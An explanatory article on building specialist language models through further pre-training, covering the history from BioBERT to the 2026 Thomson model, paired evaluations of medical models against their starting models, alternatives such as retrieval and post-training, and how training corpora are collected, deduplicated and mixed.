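# Specialist language models made by further pre-training, and how far they can be relied on

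## What further pre-training is and where specialist models came from

Further pre-training produces a specialist model by continuing the training of an existing language model on new text, often tens of billions of words from one field such as medicine, law or geoscience. The method is also called continued, continual or domain-adaptive pre-training, and many developers call it mid-training when the new text mixes selected documents with text written by another model. Developers use it to fill gaps in general training data. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observed in *K2* that geoscience texts are rare in the large public collections used to train general models, and that the strongest commercial models were closed to outside researchers who might have filled the gap.

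### How a language model learns from text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common word is usually one token, while a technical term may break into many. BioBERT, an early biomedical model, splits "immunoglobulin" into seven tokens, I, mm, uno, g, lo, bul and in (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, *BioBERT*, 2019). In *BloombergGPT* (2023), Wu, İrsoy and colleagues counted an average of 4.89 characters per token across a large collection of financial and general text, and only 3.38 for computer code.

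During pre-training the model works through text one position after another. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (about 32,000 of them in the Llama 2 models), and the training program checks how much probability went to the token that actually came next. The measure of failure is the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

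Here x_t is the token at position t, N is the number of tokens, and θ is the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. A probability of 0.5 for the right token adds 0.69 to the sum, a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, and a probability of 1 adds nothing. After each batch of text, the program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The early model BERT-base had 110 million weights; Qwen3.5-397B, a 2026 starting point for specialist models, has 397 billion. Any information the model has about rocks or contracts is stored in these weights, not in a separate set of documents.

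The formula doesn't measure whether a sentence is true, so a model that gives high probability to the usual wording of geology papers scores well even where a sentence is false.

Pre-training alone produces a raw model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or it may write more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers turn it into an instruction-following model by training it again on prompts paired with suitable answers. This difference also affects test results. Some tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, are scored only on the first word of the answer, which should be "yes" or "no". Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024), in *SaulLM-7B*, found that open models lost marks on these tasks for wordy answers that a human would have accepted, and rewrote the prompts. A model can therefore score low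 on such a test because it didn't follow the format, even if it knows the law.

### From starting model to specialist

Makers of specialist models usually begin with further pre-training and go on to supervised fine-tuning. Some then add tool training. All three stages alter the weights, but they differ in the text they use and in which parts of it count towards the loss.

In further pre-training, a model learns to predict every token in a specialist corpus, which is made up of ordinary documents from the field. It gets better at predicting the field's vocabulary, recurring facts and patterns of argument. If the starting model was raw, the result is still raw. This stage also uses most of the computing. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) report in *GeoGalactica* that further pre-training their geoscience model took 2,048 accelerator cards nearly a month, including breakdowns, while a round of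 fine-tuning on general instructions took 512 cards about a day.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. Developers can make many of these examples from existing records. Deng and colleagues, for instance, used the abstract of a geoscience paper as the prompt and its title as the correct answer. SFT can add some facts, but it mainly changes the form of the output, so that the model answers a request instead of continuing its text. Developers often follow SFT with preference training, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better.

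Tool training teaches the model to write requests to outside programs such as a literature search or a database. In one of GeoGalactica's examples, the question is about the weather in New York three million years ago. The model writes a query for a geoscience search tool, receives the results as new text, and either searches again or answers. Lin and colleagues computed the loss only on the model's own requests and final answers. This training teaches the model how to look up facts, which the tools supply when a question is asked.

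Developers vary this sequence. The SaulLM team mixed instruction data into the further pre-training, and Thomson, a 2026 model for legal and tax work, had no separate SFT stage.

### Early biomedical and legal models

Specialist models of this kind are older than chatbots. The first model commonly used as their base was BERT, which Google released in 2018 for sorting and labelling text. BERT learns by predicting randomly hidden words from the context on both sides, so further pre-training in those years meant continuing this training on new documents.

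For BioBERT, Lee and colleagues started with BERT's weights, which had been trained on 3.3 billion words of Wikipedia and books, and collected 18 billion words of biomedical abstracts and articles for further pre-training. The longest run took 23 days on eight graphics processors. The gains over the best earlier systems depended heavily on the task: 0.62 points in recognising the names of genes, drugs and diseases, 2.80 in extracting relations between them, and 12.24 in question answering. These scores are on different scales, so the figures allow only a rough comparison.

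A year later, *LEGAL-BERT* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2020) applied the approach to law. It used 12 gigabytes of statutes, court cases and contracts to compare the original BERT with two legal versions, one given further pre-training and one trained from scratch on legal text alone. The two legal versions performed about equally well, and both beat the original by modest margins, from 0.2 points in labelling EU laws to 2.5 in the harder task of identifying which human rights provisions a case involved. Choosing the fine-tuning settings carefully also made a substantial difference, so a comparison that neglects this can wrongly attribute gains to the legal corpus.

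In *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020), Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues established further pre-training as a general method. They tested whether a model already trained on a wide range of text still benefits from more training on a single domain. Starting from RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained on 160 gigabytes of text, they trained one copy each on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and Amazon reviews, with a single pass over the text. They then fine-tuned each copy on two classification tasks from its domain. As a control, they also fine-tuned a copy they had trained on an unrelated domain, to see whether any extra text would work as well.

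| Domain and tokens | Task | RoBERTa | After domain text | After unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine, 7.55 billion | Chemical–protein relations | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| | Roles of sentences in abstracts | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 |
| Computer science, 8.10 billion | Purpose of citations | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 |
| | Relations in scientific text | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| News, 6.66 billion | Partisan articles | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 |
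| | Topic of article | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| Reviews, 2.11 billion | Helpfulness of review | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| | Sentiment of review | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 |

Scores are F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of correct items a system finds with the share of its finds that are correct. Further pre-training on domain text improved scores on seven of the eight tasks and did no harm on the other. Unrelated text left the model worse than plain RoBERTa on five tasks, so the benefit comes more from the text's relevance than from the additional training. Gains tended to be larger in domains that differed more from RoBERTa's original training data. Computer science and biomedicine, which shared the least vocabulary with that data, showed the clearest improvements, while news, which RoBERTa had already seen in quantity, showed little. The largest gain, 12.4 points, was measured on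 only 139 test items and varied widely between repeated runs, so the overall pattern is more reliable than that figure.

### Specialists in the age of large language models

Models that generate text are far larger than BERT's descendants, which classify it, and for a while it was unclear whether a specialist model should start from existing weights at all. Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained one from scratch. Wu and colleagues built this model, BloombergGPT, with 50 billion weights. They collected 363 billion tokens of financial text, the latest from July 2022, and 345 billion of general text, and used 569 billion of the total in training. They reported large gains on financial tasks with no loss on general ones. *FinGPT* (2023), a paper arguing for cheaper financial models, estimated that the training took 0.65 million processor hours and cost 2.67 million dollars, and pointed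 out that changing markets would soon make the model out of date and require expensive retraining.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, made further pre-training easy. K2, the first large language model for geoscience, appeared in the same year as BloombergGPT and began from Meta's LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion weights. K2's specialist corpus held 5.5 billion tokens: 3.9 billion from about 1.1 million open-access papers, 1.5 billion from Wikipedia, and the rest from paper metadata. Bloomberg's financial text was about 66 times as large.

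Models for medicine and law followed, trained on bigger corpora. In *MEDITRON-70B*, Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2, in sizes of 7 and 70 billion weights, on 48.1 billion tokens, nearly all from research literature. Clinical guidelines supplied about 107 million training tokens, roughly a quarter of one per cent. In law, Colombo and colleagues collected 94 billion tokens for SaulLM-7B, based on the open model Mistral 7B, and had 30 billion left after removing duplicates and noise. The group's next models, presented in *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B* (Colombo, Pires and colleagues, 2024), drew on some 520 billion tokens, of which 400 billion came from legal web pages. That total was counted before cleaning, so it is not directly comparable with the 30 billion left for SaulLM-7B.

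### GeoGalactica and Thomson

Two specialist models have unusually full public records. One is GeoGalactica (2024), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and partner institutes, largely the group behind K2. Lin and colleagues started with Galactica-30B, a 30-billion-weight model that Meta had trained on scientific literature, mostly computer science and biochemistry. They continued pre-training it on 52.7 billion tokens from about 5.5 million geoscience papers, plus smaller amounts of other scientific papers and program code, then fine-tuned it and trained it to use tools. During further pre-training the loss fell from about 1.60 to 1.32. If the loss uses the natural logarithm, as is customary, the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token rose from about 20 to 27 per cent. The team also released intermediate versions from the first three quarters of that pre-training run,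 so outsiders can follow how the model changed.

Thomson-1.0-Large, from August 2026, is a model from Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw and the Reuters news agency. Chen, Parker and colleagues describe in *Thomson* how they built it from the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B, which could already follow instructions and reason at length. They first altered the values Qwen expressed on politically contested subjects and named the result Snowdon, so the company's account for general readers, *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026), gives Snowdon as the base model. They then further pre-trained Snowdon on 200 billion tokens chosen from more than 19 trillion. About a third were company documents on law, tax and news, a third were synthetic rewritings of such documents, and a third were general text, included to preserve the model's earlier abilities. Finally, they used preference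 training and reinforcement learning, in which the model's own attempts earn rewards. On the company's tests, the average score rose from 73.0 for Qwen to 78.5 for Thomson, a gain that reflects all these stages combined, while the coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9.

### Confident error, knowledge drift and uneven quality

A better average leaves open how far a professional can rely on any one answer. Three kinds of failure bear on that.

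A confident error is a false answer given with no sign of doubt, or with high stated or computed confidence. One example is a legal model citing, by name, year and page number, a judgment that no court ever gave. Kardos-Nyheim argues that law and medicine are especially exposed, because a nearly right answer there is still wrong and the consequences fall on someone other than its author. Hernández Cano and colleagues, who made Meditron, similarly advised against using it in medicine without further adaptation and testing, including randomised controlled trials.

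Knowledge drift is a growing gap between what a model states and what is true or was known. It happens when later training overwrites something the model had learned, or when the field moves on. The research papers Meditron was trained on stop in August 2023, so it could still recommend a treatment that a guideline committee withdrew the following year. Giving a model access to documents does not by itself remove the problem. Chen and colleagues point out that a medical guideline can be internally sound and still give the wrong answer once new evidence has superseded it.

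A model of uneven quality does well in some parts of its field and badly in others, which an average score hides. After its geoscience training, GeoGalactica scored 46.6 on questions from China's postgraduate entrance examination, up from Galactica's 41.2, but fell from 38.5 to 36.9 on questions from Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take at school. Lin and colleagues suspect that the corpus caused the drop, because research papers rarely explain the basics.

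## Deciding whether further pre-training is worth doing

Further pre-training is worth doing only if the specialist model does better than the general model it came from. A paired comparison tests this by giving both models the same questions, so that only the added training differs. Many developers instead compared their specialists with unrelated models, so their results also reflect differences in size, design and age. Paired comparisons of medical models from 2023 and 2024 gave mostly discouraging results. Later studies have found gains, chiefly in smaller models and in languages other than English.

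### Ten medical models against their starting models

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) compared ten medical language models with the general models they were built from. The medical models had between 7 and 70 billion weights and included both sizes of Meditron. Most of the 22 text datasets used to test them consist of exam-style questions about medical knowledge. Eight use clinicians' notes about patients, with tasks such as working out what an abbreviation stands for or whether the patient has diabetes. These notes are full of jargon and grammatical slips, and are quite different from the research articles that supplied much of the specialist training text.

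Small changes in the layout of a prompt can shift a model's score, and the best layout for one model is rarely the best for another. Jeong and colleagues therefore tuned the prompt separately for every model. They combined each of eleven formats, ten random and one default, with ten sets of worked examples, and kept whichever of the 110 combinations scored highest on a separate set of questions. If a model's makers had recommended a format, Jeong and colleagues used it and varied only the examples. For one pair of models, the two chosen formats differed mainly in whether the word "Question" was placed between asterisks or after hash signs.

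For each dataset of n questions they then computed the difference in accuracy:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^{\text{medical}} - a_i^{\text{general}}\right)$$

Here a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. To find out how much of the difference could be luck, they used a bootstrap test. They drew n questions at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, recalculated Δ, and did this 10,000 times. They counted a win for the specialist if the middle 95 per cent of the results lay wholly above zero, a loss if it lay wholly below, and a tie otherwise. The test matters because many medical datasets are small. The anatomy set has 135 questions, so a two-point lead there is a difference of about three answers.

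| Setting | Questions | Specialist wins (%) | Ties (%) | Specialist loses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples in the prompt | Medical knowledge | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
| | Clinical notes | 28.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Three examples in the prompt | Medical knowledge | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| | Clinical notes | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| After fine-tuning on the task | Medical knowledge | 53.8 | 46.2 | 0 |
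| | Clinical notes | 6.7 | 90.7 | 2.7 |

The worst row, clinical notes with three examples, rests on only 30 cases (ten models on three datasets), because the notes in the other five datasets were too long to leave room for examples. The specialists won 8, tied 5 and lost 17. They lost some of those cases because their answers were in the wrong format. Jeong and colleagues marked an answer wrong unless it matched one of the options exactly. When they restricted the models to the option letters, losses in that row fell to 13 and wins rose to 10. On knowledge questions with three examples, the same restriction reduced losses from 38.2 to 14.6 per cent, and most cases became ties. The results are therefore better evidence that the training failed to improve the models than that it badly damaged them.

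After fine-tuning on the task itself, the specialists had a small but real advantage on knowledge questions, where they gained 1.6 points on average and never lost. On clinical notes nearly every comparison was a tie, so any benefit from the medical text did not carry over to work on patients' records. To limit costs, Jeong and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights at this stage, and full fine-tuning could give a different answer. They also left out open-ended questions, where a specialist might do better.

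Not all ten models were made by further pre-training in the strict sense. The three Med42 models were trained largely on question sets and instructions, Clinical-Camel partly on chat logs, and the two OpenBioLLM models on undisclosed data. The other four, BioMistral, BioMedGPT-LM and the two Meditrons, were trained mainly on research articles. They account for 12 of the 30 cases above, with 3 wins, 2 ties and 7 losses, almost the same proportions as the whole group.

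### Why earlier papers reported gains

Of the seven papers that introduced these text models, three did not compare the new model with its starting model, and none tested whether the differences were statistically significant. Some comparisons were also unequal. For example, the Meditron paper compared its model, fine-tuned on medical exam questions, with a rival that had received only a prompt.

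Jeong and colleagues measured the effect of two such habits. They tuned the prompt for the specialist alone, gave the same prompt to the starting model, and counted any lead as a win. The specialists' win rate rose from 9.0 to 74.2 per cent on knowledge questions without examples, and from 28.0 to 60.0 per cent on clinical notes. For Clinical-Camel on knowledge questions with three examples, the choice of prompt alone reversed the result. Even with the significance test in place, the model went from no wins and 36.4 per cent losses to 54.5 per cent wins and no losses.

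The general models may also have already learned most of what further pre-training could teach them. Most of these specialists trained on articles from PubMed, the main public index of biomedical research, and widely used collections for training general models already contain PubMed text. Jeong and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation, but it is hard to check when developers keep their training data secret. It fits the earlier RoBERTa experiments, in which further pre-training on news, already plentiful in the original data, helped least.

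### Paired comparisons since 2025

Work in astronomy shows how much the result can depend on the starting model and the quality of the text. In *AstroMLab 2*, Pan, Nguyen and Ting (2024) found that astronomy models built on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 scored below Llama 2 itself. Cleaner training text, such as summaries of papers, recovered part of the loss, and the 70-billion-weight version could improve on its starting model. The group's later models started from the stronger Llama 3.1. *AstroMLab 3* (2024) describes one with 8 billion weights and reports that it performed about as well in astronomy as GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model. The group kept the review articles behind its test questions out of the corpus so that the model could not simply recall them. *AstroMLab 4* (2025) presents a 70-billion-weight successor whose further pre-training took about 168,000 processor-hours.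 Both models also went through supervised fine-tuning and model merging, so their final scores reflect more than the astronomy text.

The most useful evidence in favour of the method comes from German medicine. Doll, Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, trained three instruction-following models on 7.3 million medical documents filtered from the German web, passing over the text twice. They then averaged the weights of each result with those of its starting model, to restore its ability to follow instructions. On four sets of German medical exam questions, all three finished ahead of their starting models:

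| Starting model | Weights | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 49.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 billion | 59.1 | 65.3 |
| Mistral-Small | 24 billion | 71.9 | 74.9 |

The two smaller models' gains are well over twice their standard errors, treating the scores before and after training as independent. The largest model's gain is about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Every model received the same kind of prompt with one example, which avoids favouring the specialist but is less thorough than tuning the prompt for each model. Doll and colleagues also had another language model judge free-text answers. The adapted Qwen model beat its starting model in 66 per cent of these comparisons, while the adapted 24-billion-parameter model lost to its starting model overall. The adapted Mistral-7B did better than its starting model overall,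 but it mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, compared with 12 before training.

Exposure to German contributed more to the finished model's gain than the medical content did, at least for a model that had seen less German than English. Doll and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen on the same amount of random German web text, less than one per cent of it medical. Before merging, that copy gained 2.6 points, against 5.8 for the medical version. After merging, the gains were 3.9 and 6.2, so selecting medical text added only 2.3 points.

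In a follow-up study, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) tracked eight Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights through the same kind of training. Judged answer quality reached 90 per cent of its eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while exam accuracy took 3.5 billion. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but separate scores for style and factuality showed a similar pattern, with helpfulness and clarity levelling off early while factuality kept improving. A team that stops when the answers begin to read well may therefore stop too soon. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians, only two of the eight models scored higher after the training than before it. Where factual precision matters most, Doll and colleagues recommend looking beyond further pre-training to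 retrieval from curated medical sources.

*MedLLM* (2026) reports an extreme case of the same gap in a model with only 0.1 billion weights. Further pre-training halved the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error equal to the exponential of the loss) on medical text. Yet the model correctly answered only 27.9 per cent of the questions in one medical exam set, where guessing among four options would give 25 per cent. A model this small can evidently learn the style of medical prose without storing many of its facts.

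Results outside medicine are more encouraging but rest on a narrower measure. In a 2025 study of Portuguese law, medicine and accounting, Malaquias Junior and co-workers gave Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights further pre-training. According to Doll and colleagues' summary, the specialists beat general models at every size for the same computing budget, and their advantage grew with size. The study measured perplexity on multiple-choice questions, so it does not show how well the models would answer in free text.

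### What Thomson gained and what it cost

Thomson is a far larger test than any of these. On the company's ten legal tests it averaged 78.4, against 73.3 for its starting model, Qwen3.5-397B. The first stage, which realigned the model's political values, lowered the average slightly to 72.7, and the later stages together raised it by 5.7 points. The published scores do not show how much each later stage contributed, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to further pre-training.

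Chen and colleagues ran one experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect. They varied the amount of further pre-training and how strongly it changed the weights, merged the results with the earlier model in different proportions, and gave all versions the same budget for later training. Strong further pre-training followed by a cautious merge produced better results than no further pre-training on both specialist and general tests. Gentler further pre-training without merging brought no improvement on either. The chart reports these results on a standardised scale, so we can tell the direction of the effect but not how many of the 5.7 points came from this stage.

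The final training run took three weeks and cost under 450,000 dollars in processor time, about one per cent of the roughly 40 million dollars spent on the whole programme. That total includes staff, experts, suppliers and earlier experiments, and most of it went on research and infrastructure that the company can use again. The team had at most three dozen engineers and scientists and used no more than 368 processors at any one time. A budget based only on the final run would badly underestimate the cost of a first attempt.

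Such a gain also becomes less valuable as general models improve. Chen and colleagues estimate that their training was worth up to seven months of progress by the leading companies. GLM-5.2, a general model from June 2026, already averaged 78.1 on the same legal tests, almost the same as Thomson. A buyer interested only in that average could have waited for a newer model. The case for Thomson depends more on benefits that waiting could not provide, such as control over the model and the use of private documents, and on whether the company can cheaply repeat the training with each new starting model.

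### Retrieval, post-training and an earlier start

With retrieval, developers leave the model's weights unchanged and give it relevant documents when it answers a question. OpenAI used retrieval for Astra for Law, launched in September 2026. *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* (Riley, 2026) describes it as the general model GPT-6 Astra with instructions for legal analysis and a search index of American cases, statutes and regulations. The index covers more than 230 million web addresses, and OpenAI adds sources daily. On 200 legal research questions, Astra for Law passed the check for overall correctness 54 per cent of the time, compared with 38.7 per cent for the same model with ordinary web search.

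That comparison isolates the contribution of the index and instructions, since both systems used the same model at the same effort. The 15-point gain can't be compared directly with Thomson's five points because the tests differ, and OpenAI chose this one, which rewards finding the right authority. The system still failed on 46 per cent of the questions. The attraction for a law firm is that the supplier pays for training and for keeping the index current. The drawback is that the firm depends on the supplier. At launch, only selected firms had access, and OpenAI had announced neither a date nor a price for the version that software companies could build on.

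Post-training alone changes a model's weights without further pre-training on a specialist corpus. Harvey, a legal software company, used this approach for Tenet, the first model of its own. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* explains that the company started from the open-weight Kimi K3 and trained it for long legal assignments with help from Fireworks AI, a training provider. Harvey used reinforcement learning on a mixture that ZenML's *Post-Training Open-Weight Models for Long-Horizon Legal Agent Tasks* (2026) lists as synthetic, public legal and human expert data.

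Harvey's benchmark counts a task as complete only when the work meets all of an expert's criteria. Plushcap's *Post-training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long-horizon legal work*, a summary of an account by the training partner, Fireworks AI, reports that Tenet completed 19.7 per cent of tasks held back from training and Kimi K3 completed 10.8 per cent. Fireworks AI also reports no significant loss on tests of legal knowledge. Tenet's release included improvements to the software that runs the model through a task, and these may explain part of the gain. The set-up has a large effect on scores. Kimi reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis, using simpler software and its own procedure, obtained 26.7 per cent on this benchmark from Kimi K3 without the further training. The effect of the training can therefore be judged only by comparing models in the same set-up.

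Tenet nevertheless shows that a company can nearly double the amount of legal work a model finishes without first training it on billions of tokens of legal text. Harvey's motive for building Tenet was partly commercial, since its product had been built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* describes Tenet as a way to stop renting them.

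A more radical option is to include the specialist text while the general model is still learning, instead of only afterwards. In 2026 researchers tested this on chemistry, music notation and mathematical proofs, using a collection of about 300 million tokens for each. They trained models of one billion weights on 200 billion tokens, drawing up to 5 per cent of these from one collection and repeating it as necessary. They then trained each model further on that collection alone. For comparison, they trained other models on the specialist text only in the last step.

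| Collection | Reduction in final loss on specialist text | Saving in pre-training tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-weight model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music notation | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The saving is the reduction in pre-training needed to match the comparison model's best result. A figure above 100 per cent in the last column means that the small model outperformed one three times its size that was trained on the specialist text only at the end. Early exposure also reduced forgetting. Models given the specialist text late still did not catch up when the researchers mixed general text into the last step, which is the usual remedy for forgetting. With very small collections, the advantage of early exposure could disappear because the model was trained on the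 same passages too many times. For music collections of 30 million tokens, introducing the specialist text near the end of pre-training worked better.

These are small improvements in loss, in models far smaller than those professionals use. The collections were also small. GeoGalactica's geoscience papers contain about 175 times as many tokens. The method also requires an organisation to pre-train a general model itself. The researchers calculated that a one-billion-weight model made this way would become cheaper than a fine-tuned three-billion-weight model only after generating about a trillion tokens. For most organisations, it is much cheaper to start from an open-weight model that someone else has paid to train.

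### Conditions that favour each choice

The four options differ in what they require and in what they can alter.

| Option | Data needed | Main cost | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval over a general model | A current, searchable collection of documents | The index and a fee for each use | The facts available for an answer |
| Post-training only | Realistic tasks and a reliable way to grade them | Expert time and repeated attempts by the model | How the model plans, writes and completes work |
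| Further pre-training, then post-training | Billions of tokens from the field, general text and graded tasks | For Thomson, 40 million dollars in all; for the German Qwen model, about 4,100 processor-hours for the further pre-training alone | Language, vocabulary and stored knowledge, as well as working habits |
| Specialist text from the start | Specialist text and hundreds of billions of general tokens | Pre-training a whole model | The same, with less forgetting and possibly a smaller model |

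Retrieval is the sensible first choice when answers depend on particular documents, when those documents change often, or when the reader has to check a source. It needs no training, and a team can replace the underlying model as soon as a better one appears. If the model finds the right documents but handles them badly, post-training is the next thing to try, provided experts can describe good work and grade enough examples.

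Further pre-training makes most sense where the starting model is demonstrably weak in the field's language or content, because the text is in a less common language or has never been public. Privacy rules can strengthen the case by forcing a hospital or law firm to run a small model on its own machines. In the German follow-up study, further pre-training raised a 7-billion-weight model's judged score against a 14-billion-weight model that had not had this training from 0.26 to 0.46, where 0.5 would mean the two were equal. An organisation able to run the larger model could have used that instead. The case is weakest for training a strong recent model on public English research papers. Most of the medical models that failed to beat their starting models were made much like this.

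Even in a favourable field, the organisation needs enough money for merging and later training, and enough expected use to justify repeating the work when the next general model is released. Including specialist text from the start of pre-training suits the few organisations that plan to pre-train a model anyway, work in a field far removed from ordinary web text, and expect to use the model heavily for years.

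## Assembling the specialist corpus

Before further pre-training, a team has to choose and prepare the training text. GeoGalactica's makers focused on collecting papers and converting them to plain text. Two years later, Thomson's makers discarded more than 98 per cent of their available text and used language models to rewrite some of the rest.

### Choosing sources

Lin and colleagues began gathering geoscience papers in early 2020 and were still adding to the collection in 2023. They started with a public list of journals and worked with specialists to add respected ones in fields from hydrogeology to palaeontology, reaching 849 journals. Their software took each paper's details from the publisher's website and then downloaded the paper, collecting 5,980,293 papers in total. Choosing papers by journal is a crude quality filter, because editors and reviewers have already rejected some weak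 work.

Some fields need a wider range of writing. Alibaba's *IndustryLLM* (2026) describes a model for industrial purchasing, where buyers and engineering standards often use different words for the same part. A buyer may misspell the steel grade 42CrMo or give only the digits of a national standard. The company therefore combined about 5 billion tokens of standards and technical reference works with 10 billion from marketplace records and buyers' enquiries, stripped of personal details, and 25 billion from industrial web pages.

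### Converting PDFs to text

A PDF records where characters sit on a page, but a program often cannot determine the order in which to read them, so columns, footnotes and tables can run together. Lin and colleagues used Grobid, an open-source program that recovers a paper's headings and paragraphs and marks the position of its figures, tables and formulas. Character-recognition software then converted each table to Markdown, a plain-text format that keeps the rows and columns, and each formula to a line of typesetting code. A set of rules removed formulas malformed during conversion.

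The team kept the figure captions but dropped the images. They also replaced each numbered citation, such as "[12]", with the title of the cited paper. Finally, they joined all the documents end to end and cut the result into blocks of 2,048 tokens. The average geoscience paper has about 9,500 tokens, so its conclusions are usually not in the same block as its methods.

Conversion errors are hard to notice. If the software loses a minus sign or shifts a column of measurements, the sentence or table may still look normal, and the model learns from it like any other text. Lin and colleagues released their converter but gave no error rate in their description of it. A team can estimate the error rate by comparing a random sample of converted pages with the originals, adding extra pages that contain tables and formulas.

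### Removing duplicates, poor documents and test questions

The same paper may appear as a preprint, a journal article and a copy on a university website. Extra copies waste training time and make the model more likely to memorise their wording. When preparing the corpus for Thomson, Chen and colleagues removed exact copies from the sources where an analysis had shown this was needed. They then rejected documents that were too similar to others, measuring similarity by shared word sequences and by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Lin and colleagues describe no such step in their main account of the GeoGalactica corpus. That corpus holds 5,548,479 geoscience documents, about 430,000 fewer than they collected, and they do not explain the difference.

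Quality filters usually begin with simple rules, such as rejecting very short or repetitive documents, and continue with trained models. Alibaba used two models to filter web pages. One picked out pages in six industrial categories. The other, trained to imitate a larger language model's ratings, scored them from 0 to 10 for teaching value and information density. Neither model checks whether a page is true, and Alibaba points out that a well-written paragraph can cite an expired standard or reverse the sign of a permitted deviation.

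The corpus also has to exclude test questions, because a model trained on them may score well from memory. The usual method is to search the corpus for long runs of words that also occur in the tests. Chen and colleagues searched for runs of 13 words before selecting any documents, so that no later step could bring a test item back.

This search misses questions that appear in different words. Rewriting the training text can also bring in test questions, since the model that does the rewriting may have seen the test in its own training. Alibaba concedes that its search couldn't catch every paraphrase. It also used its model's mistakes on IndustryBench, its own set of 2,049 purchasing questions, to decide what training text to create, so it treats that test as a development aid rather than an independent measure.

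A test written after the corpus is complete avoids most of these problems. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *HuatuoGPT-II, One-stage Training for Medical Adaption of LLMs*, tested their Chinese medical model on a pharmacists' licensing exam held two weeks after they stopped collecting data. The 13-billion-parameter version averaged 52.3 across the exam's two tracks, compared with 48.1 for GPT-4.

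### Setting the mixture and counting what the model read

In each batch of GeoGalactica's training, 80 per cent of the text came from geoscience papers, 10 per cent from the preprint server arXiv and 10 per cent from program code, which the team expected to improve reasoning. The run had 7,324 steps, each covering 4,096 sequences of 2,048 tokens:

$$7{,}324 \times 4{,}096 \times 2{,}048 \approx 61.4 \text{ billion tokens}$$

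Multiplying by the batch shares gives the amount the model read from each source.

| Source | Documents | Tokens collected | Tokens read | Share of source read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoscience papers | 5,548,479 | 52.7 billion | 49.2 billion | 93% |
| arXiv papers | 742,835 | 13.7 billion | 6.1 billion | 45% |
| Program code | 3,456,887 | 12.4 billion | 6.1 billion | 49% |
| Total | 9,748,201 | 78.9 billion | 61.4 billion | 78% |

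GeoGalactica therefore made slightly less than one pass over its geoscience papers, so a finding reported in only one paper appeared in its training at most once.

Lin and colleagues give three different totals for the training text. Their data table lists the 78 billion tokens they collected, and their account of the training run gives 60 billion, roughly the amount the model was trained on. Their abstract gives 65 billion, which is close to the 66.4 billion tokens in the geoscience and arXiv papers combined, but they don't explain this figure. Corpus size can differ from the amount of text processed in training for other models too. Alibaba's corpus holds about 100 billion tokens, but the company trained on it for several passes, so its model processed far more than that.

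Later developers have tended to give the specialist text a smaller share. Alibaba tried different proportions in nine short runs on a 2-billion-weight model, then chose 40 per cent industrial text and 60 per cent general text. It cut the industrial share to 20 per cent for the last phase of training. GeoGalactica's mixture, by contrast, had no ordinary general text for replay.

### From 19 trillion tokens to 200 billion

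Unlike the GeoGalactica team, Thomson Reuters had far more text than it could afford to train on. Its own archives include decades of news, contracts, company filings, court decisions, statutes and guidance for practitioners. Working with DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, Chen and colleagues cut these archives and the public collections down to the final 200 billion tokens, favouring documents that resembled the work the model would do. Company documents, rewritten versions of them and general text for replay each make up about a third of the corpus.

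The team worked out the selection rules on two small models of 8 billion weights, using public documents in place of the private ones. This kept the cost down, but small models produce noisy scores, and scores on many tests hardly change when the training data improves. To find useful tests, the team ran a selection of candidates on twelve versions of another model, saved at successive points in its training, and kept those on which scores rose reliably. Fewer than a third of the candidates had a rank correlation above 0.7 between score and amount of training. The trials also showed that the general third of the corpus should be selected as carefully as the rest. When the team replaced a public replay collection with a more carefully selected one, scores rose by an average of 5.4 points on coding tests and by 7.2 points on a test of reading biomedical abstracts.

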